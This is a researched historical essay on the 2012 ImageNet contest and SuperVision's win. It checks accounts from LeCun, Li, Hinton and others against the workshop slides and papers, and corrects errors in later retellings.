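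A related worry is that researchers who use the same test for years gradually fit their systems to it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested systems on new photographs, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, so the published scores were too optimistic even for similar photographs. However, improvements on the old test went with even larger improvements on the new one, so the old scores still showed which systems were better. The danger was smaller for the 2012 result because the test photographs were new that year and the organisers withheld the labels.

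Photographs that differ more from ImageNet's are harder still for models. ObjectNet is a test set designed to control for biases in earlier datasets. *Contemplating realworld object classification*, a reanalysis of ObjectNet, reports that models did consistently better when they were given only the object instead of the whole picture, as one would expect if backgrounds cause errors. But many ObjectNet photographs were hard for people to recognise too, so a low score there doesn't always reflect mistakes that a person would avoid.

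The objection is strongest against claims that computers had come to see as well as people. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained human's error rate at about 5% and says that ResNet, the network that won in 2015 with 3.57%, was the first to beat it. The human figure closely matches a result from the study by Russakovsky and her co-authors, in which one person practised on 500 photographs and then had an error rate of 5.1%. A second person, who practised on only 100, had an error rate of 12.0%. Nearly half of the second person's mistakes came from not thinking of the right category among the thousand. Confusing similar breeds and species accounted for 37% of the first person's mistakes but only 7% of GoogLeNet's. GoogLeNet missed small or thin objects that people recognised easily, such as an ant on a stem. The contest rewarded knowledge of dog breeds that most people lack,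 and a single error rate does not show that people and networks made different kinds of mistakes.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, compared people and models more carefully, using five trained people and labels that allowed several correct answers per photograph. Only the latest models of 2020 matched the best of the five people overall. On the 590 object categories, people were still 4% more accurate than the best model on ImageNet's photographs and 11% more accurate on the new photographs that Recht and his colleagues had collected.

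Researchers also found the original ImageNet database's categories for people "highly problematic", which led to changes, according to Luccioni and Crawford's *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (2024). The fault is serious, but it has little bearing on whether SuperVision recognised objects better than its rivals.

The organisers retired the classification contest in 2017, when the winning error rate was 2.25%. By then, a lower error rate would have been little evidence of how well a program could see. In 2012, the best two teams were ten percentage points apart, so the contest was still useful for comparing methods.

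## How the session came to be called a turning point

### The organisers' slides

In their slides from Florence, the organisers did not claim that anything historic had happened. Near the end, under "What we have learned", Deng and colleagues list one promising technique for each year of the contest: locality-constrained linear coding (a way of encoding hand-designed features) for 2010, improved Fisher vectors for 2011, and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) for 2012. The table does not set CNNs apart from the older methods, although an earlier chart shows the sharp drop in the best error rate in 2012.

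Below the table, the organisers note that ImageNet had more than 400 citations and that ECCV had given its best-paper award to "Segmentation Propagation in ImageNet". On the next slide they ask, "Should we run ILSVRC 2013?" They then list possible tasks, including detection across all 1,000 categories, and two practical concerns, data collection and budget. The question may only have been meant to open the discussion, but it could also have been serious, because 107 registrations had led to published results for only seven teams. The contest continued, and ImageNet (2013) announced a detection task with 200 categories.

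The sober tone of the slides is weak evidence of what the organisers thought. They wrote them before the discussion, and they had invited two of the losing teams to speak. Li had also flown in from California because of the result.

### Verdicts from the following months

Hinton was much bolder in the online course he was teaching that autumn. In the lecture *Convolutional nets for object recognition*, he described results that had come in since the course began. He called the difference between SuperVision's 16% error rate and its rivals' 26% "a huge gap", which such contests don't normally produce. He thought there was "no looking back" and that all the best systems for recognising objects in still images would from then on use big, deep neural networks. As one of the winners, Hinton had reason to be enthusiastic, but his prediction could be tested, and within two years almost every team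 in the contest was using CNNs.

John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who was not on the team, reviewed the year in *Deep Learning 2012* and called it "a significant capability breakout", a rare event in research. He gave four signs: a win on the prediction-contest website Kaggle, the wide adoption of deep learning for speech recognition, support from industry and, last, gains in image recognition. Langford thus treated ImageNet as one part of a broader advance. At least one online commenter in 2013 already gave it a larger role, calling the win the recent defining moment in computer vision.

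### LeCun's remark

The most quoted remark about the session comes from Yann LeCun, who reportedly stood up after Krizhevsky's talk and called the network "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision", adding "This is proof." Understanding AI takes the quotation from *Genius Makers*, a book by the journalist Cade Metz. The book came out in 2021, more than eight years after the session, and seems to be the earliest source for the quotation.

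LeCun had good reason to be pleased, because SuperVision had won with the type of network he had developed, and vision researchers had recently rejected his work. On *Machine Learning*, a podcast recorded after he had left Meta, he told Mitchell about a paper his group had submitted to the 2012 meeting of CVPR, a leading vision conference. The paper used a CNN to label every pixel of an image with the kind of object it belonged to. By his account, the results were state of the art and the system ran fifty times faster than the runner-up, but all three reviews were very negative. One reviewer asked why anyone would learn features that could be built in by hand.

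In the prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues also recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun. They say the reviewers objected that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. LeCun mostly remembers the reviewers' disbelief that a method they had never heard of could work so well.

On the podcast, LeCun calls the ImageNet result "a bombshell" and says the room was packed because people had already heard about it. This is consistent with the organisers having sent the scores to participants four days earlier. He also says that Krizhevsky didn't try to explain what a convolutional network was, and that to most of the audience it was "a UFO". This is hard to reconcile with the slides, which start with a single neuron and go on to a simple one-dimensional convolutional network. Perhaps the explanation was too quick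 to help the people who needed it. In an earlier interview, LeCun was more careful about the audience, saying that senior researchers knew what these networks were and that younger ones didn't.

He describes the session in both interviews without mentioning the remark. People often leave out what they said themselves, so the omission is only weak evidence against the quotation. He may well have said something like it, but Metz is the only source for the exact words.

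### An earthquake, as told in 2018

*La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of neural networks by social scientists, contains the most vivid account, from an anonymous French computer-vision researcher. In an interview on 12 March 2018, the researcher called the result a *séisme*, an earthquake. In this telling, Hinton knows nothing about computer vision and has shut Krizhevsky in a box until the network works. Krizhevsky then announces his score to a packed room, and the field's leading figures protest that the method can't work for harder kinds of recognition.

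Someone asks whether the models are invariant, meaning that their answers stay the same if the image moves. Krizhevsky doesn't understand the question, and LeCun gets up at the back of the room to answer it. Li asks LeCun whether these models are fundamentally different from the ones he invented in the 1980s. LeCun, delighted, replies that they are exactly the same.

Several details can be checked against the documents:

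| Detail | Interview | Documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SuperVision's error rate | 17% | 15.3%, or 16.4% without extra data |
| Next three teams | 27.03%, 27.18%, 27.68% | 26.17%, 26.98%, 27.06% |
| Parameters in the network | 100 million | 60 million |
| Krizhevsky's age | "like 17" | He had written a master's thesis in 2009 |

The age is obviously a joke, and the other errors are ordinary for a memory more than five years old. The 17% figure may come from the paper, where it is the network's error rate on the 2010 photographs. The researcher remembers the ten-point margin correctly. The protest about harder tasks matches the doubts about detection that Malik and Girshick recorded, and Metz also describes LeCun standing up to speak.

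The exchange about invariance is harder to believe as told. Krizhevsky had trained the network on shifted patches of each photograph and had a slide about it, so he must have had something to say about shifted images. He might have misheard, or LeCun might have answered first.

"Exactly the same" is also an exaggeration, whoever said it first. LeCun told Mitchell that training deep networks from end to end had required a better activation function than tanh, proper normalisation and a few tricks. The networks also differed in size. Understanding AI points out that LeCun's 1998 network for reading documents had 60,000 parameters, a thousandth as many as SuperVision's.

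The researcher was not a neutral source. Cardon and colleagues drew on three anonymous interviews, all with French computer scientists who had taken part in the revival of neural networks. The passage reads like a victory story in which an outsider who doesn't know the field stuns its experts, and it doesn't make clear whether the researcher was in the room. Cardon and his co-authors themselves call it colourful. They use it to show how a research community reacts when a long-marginalised approach suddenly succeeds, and they remark that the episode is becoming legendary.

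### Li's accounts

Li had spent years on the ImageNet dataset against advice, and SuperVision's win was the best evidence so far that the effort had been worthwhile. In her memoir, *The Worlds I See* (2023), she describes her doubts about the contest, her disbelief at the result and the flight to Florence, "a twenty-hour slog of sleep deprivation and cramped elbow room". In a 2024 interview at the Computer History Museum, she described the moment as the first time neural networks, big data and GPU computing had come together.

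Li told the story again in San Francisco in June 2025, in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). She said a graduate student contacted her at home late one night about a result that stood out. When the organisers looked into it, they found "an old algorithm" with "a couple of tweaks", and the size of the improvement surprised them. This makes the question in the French interview more believable, because Li supposedly asked LeCun about the method's age.

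The transcript puts the workshop at "ICCV Florence", but ICCV, the International Conference on Computer Vision, is a different meeting from ECCV. The 2013 ImageNet workshop was at ICCV, so Li may have mixed up the two years, or the transcriber may have misheard one letter. She also remembers the results arriving around the end of summer, but going by the contest's dates, the late-night message probably came in early October, unless SuperVision entered well before the deadline.

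None of these accounts comes from Krizhevsky or a member of a losing team. The slides that Oxford and ISI showed that afternoon list the scores but don't record how anyone reacted to losing.

### How the label spread

By 2015 the win was an established part of the field's history. In a review of deep learning for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton called SuperVision's paper "a breakthrough" that almost halved the error rate and "precipitated the rapid adoption of deep learning" in computer vision. The error rate fell by about two fifths, so "almost halved" is generous.

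The 2017 reprint went further, with a new prologue in which Krizhevsky and colleagues write that their network "triggered an overdue paradigm shift in computer vision". This is the closest of these accounts to Krizhevsky's own, though he shares it with Sutskever and Hinton. Neither the prologue nor the epilogue mentions the session in Florence. In the epilogue, they call the vision community's response impressive, give much of the credit to the pioneers of CNNs, and describe Li's dataset as "the essential missing ingredient". Li and Deng looked back on the contest the same year, in slides published by ImageNet (2017), under the heading "A Revolution in Deep Learning".

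At first the claim was mostly about computer vision, but later versions cover AI in general. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, call 2012 "the biggest turning point" in the story of ImageNet and "a watershed moment for the AI community". By 2024, Understanding AI was crediting AlexNet with starting the boom that has continued to the present. In 2025, Li told an audience that the world now knows the event as the "AlexNet moment".

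Most of the people who gave the event its reputation had a stake in it, because they had won the contest, pioneered the method or built the dataset. They may still be right, and Google's behaviour is useful evidence because it cost money. Within months of the contest, Google paid $44 million for a company that Hinton and his two students had just set up.

In Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019), LeCun calls the ImageNet result the key event of the deep learning revolution but traces the revolution's start to an earlier Canadian research programme, whose ideas began to catch on around 2007. That year, he told Mitchell, NIPS rejected a workshop on deep learning, so he and his colleagues held an unofficial one, and hundreds of people came.

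In LibreTexts' *Recent progress in image recognition*, a chapter from his textbook, Michael Nielsen imagines a historian in 2100 who identifies 2011 to 2015, and probably a few years more, as the time of the great breakthroughs.

### Mistakes in later retellings

Pinecone's *ImageNet* traces the deep learning revolution to 30 September 2012 and says AlexNet won the contest that day, which was actually the deadline for entries. KubeDojo's *The ImageNet Smash* gets the sequence of dates right.

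Packt's *The relationship between Caffe and Caffe2* mistakenly places the presentation of the winning result at NIPS. The mistake is understandable because the team's paper appeared there in December, but the scores had been public for weeks by then. The text also traces the field's name, "deep learning", to the many layers of networks like this one. But LeCun and his colleagues were already using the name in 2007, and he says they adopted it partly because people had come to mock the term "neural net".

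Li and Krishna write that AlexNet's accuracy was 41% higher than the runner-up's, but it was the error rate that was 41% lower. AlexNet's accuracy was 84.7% against 73.8%, or about 15% higher. Li and Krishna also give an error rate of 33.6% for the start of the competition "back in 2009", but the contest began in 2010, and the winner's error rate that year was 28.2%.

Claims that something happened "for the first time" do more harm, because they take credit from other people. Li and Krishna say that the 2012 team was the first to apply a CNN to object recognition, but SuperVision's paper cites earlier work that did so, including a 2004 paper by LeCun and two co-authors. Packt's claim that Krizhevsky was the first to train a CNN with many layers on GPUs is also wrong.

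### The earlier contest wins

Dan Cireşan and his colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, had been training deep CNNs on GPUs since at least 2011. Between May 2011 and September 2012 their networks won four image contests, one on recognising traffic signs, one on Chinese handwriting and two on different kinds of microscope image.

LeCun and colleagues wrote in their *Nature* review that mainstream researchers in computer vision and machine learning had largely abandoned CNNs until the 2012 ImageNet contest. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Jürgen Schmidhuber calls this misleading and points to a 2011 traffic-sign contest entered by the IDSIA system, which he co-authored. He says the system made half as many errors as people did and a third as many as the next-best program, which LeCun had co-authored. He also says this was the first time a program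 had beaten people at visual pattern recognition in a controlled contest.

Schmidhuber is defending his own group's work, but the record supports him on who came first. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe their two-GPU design as "somewhat similar" to one by Cireşan's team. They note that the two halves of SuperVision's network exchanged data, while Cireşan's networks ran as independent columns. In The Singju Post's transcript, Li says that two GPUs were put together for deep learning for the first time. She may be right about splitting one network in this way, but she would be wrong if she meant that GPUs were new to the field.

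Schmidhuber's examples are weaker evidence against the claim that the mainstream had neglected CNNs, because a team can win contests with a method that most of its field ignores. In Florence, every classification team except SuperVision had used hand-designed features. LeCun joked to Mitchell that in 2012 you couldn't get a paper into CVPR if you used neural networks, and that by 2014 you couldn't get one in if you didn't. But the neglect was not total, since CVPR accepted a paper on deep neural networks by Cireşan's team for its 2012 meeting, though it rejected LeCun's.

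Speech recognition had changed earlier as well. In slides from June 2013, LeCun described deep learning as the hottest topic in that field for the previous two years. It had broken a few long-standing records, and Microsoft and Google had put it into products. Hinton's group had trained a speech network on Nvidia GPUs in 2009. This casts doubt on Li and Krishna's statement that neural networks were not widely used until the 2012 contest. It also means that two of Li's three elements, neural networks and GPUs, had already been combined.

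The usual reply is that ImageNet made the result much harder to dismiss. Vision researchers had long discounted successes on small or simple images, which Hinton calls "a fairly reasonable thing to think" in *Convolutional nets for object recognition*. The contest had a hundred times as many classes as handwritten digit recognition, and each image had at least a hundred times as many pixels. The photographs showed three-dimensional scenes with varied lighting, clutter and partly hidden objects. Traffic signs are harder than digits, but they are flat, come in standard designs and are made to be easy to recognise.

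The strength of the losing teams mattered too. Hinton describes Oxford's group as possibly the best in Europe and praises the French national laboratories and Xerox's European centre. All of them had scored within about a point of Tokyo's 26%, which made 26% look like the limit of what good researchers could do with the standard methods. A ten-point loss by some of their strongest groups was harder for vision researchers to dismiss than a traffic-sign contest, which they could say had little to do with their own work.
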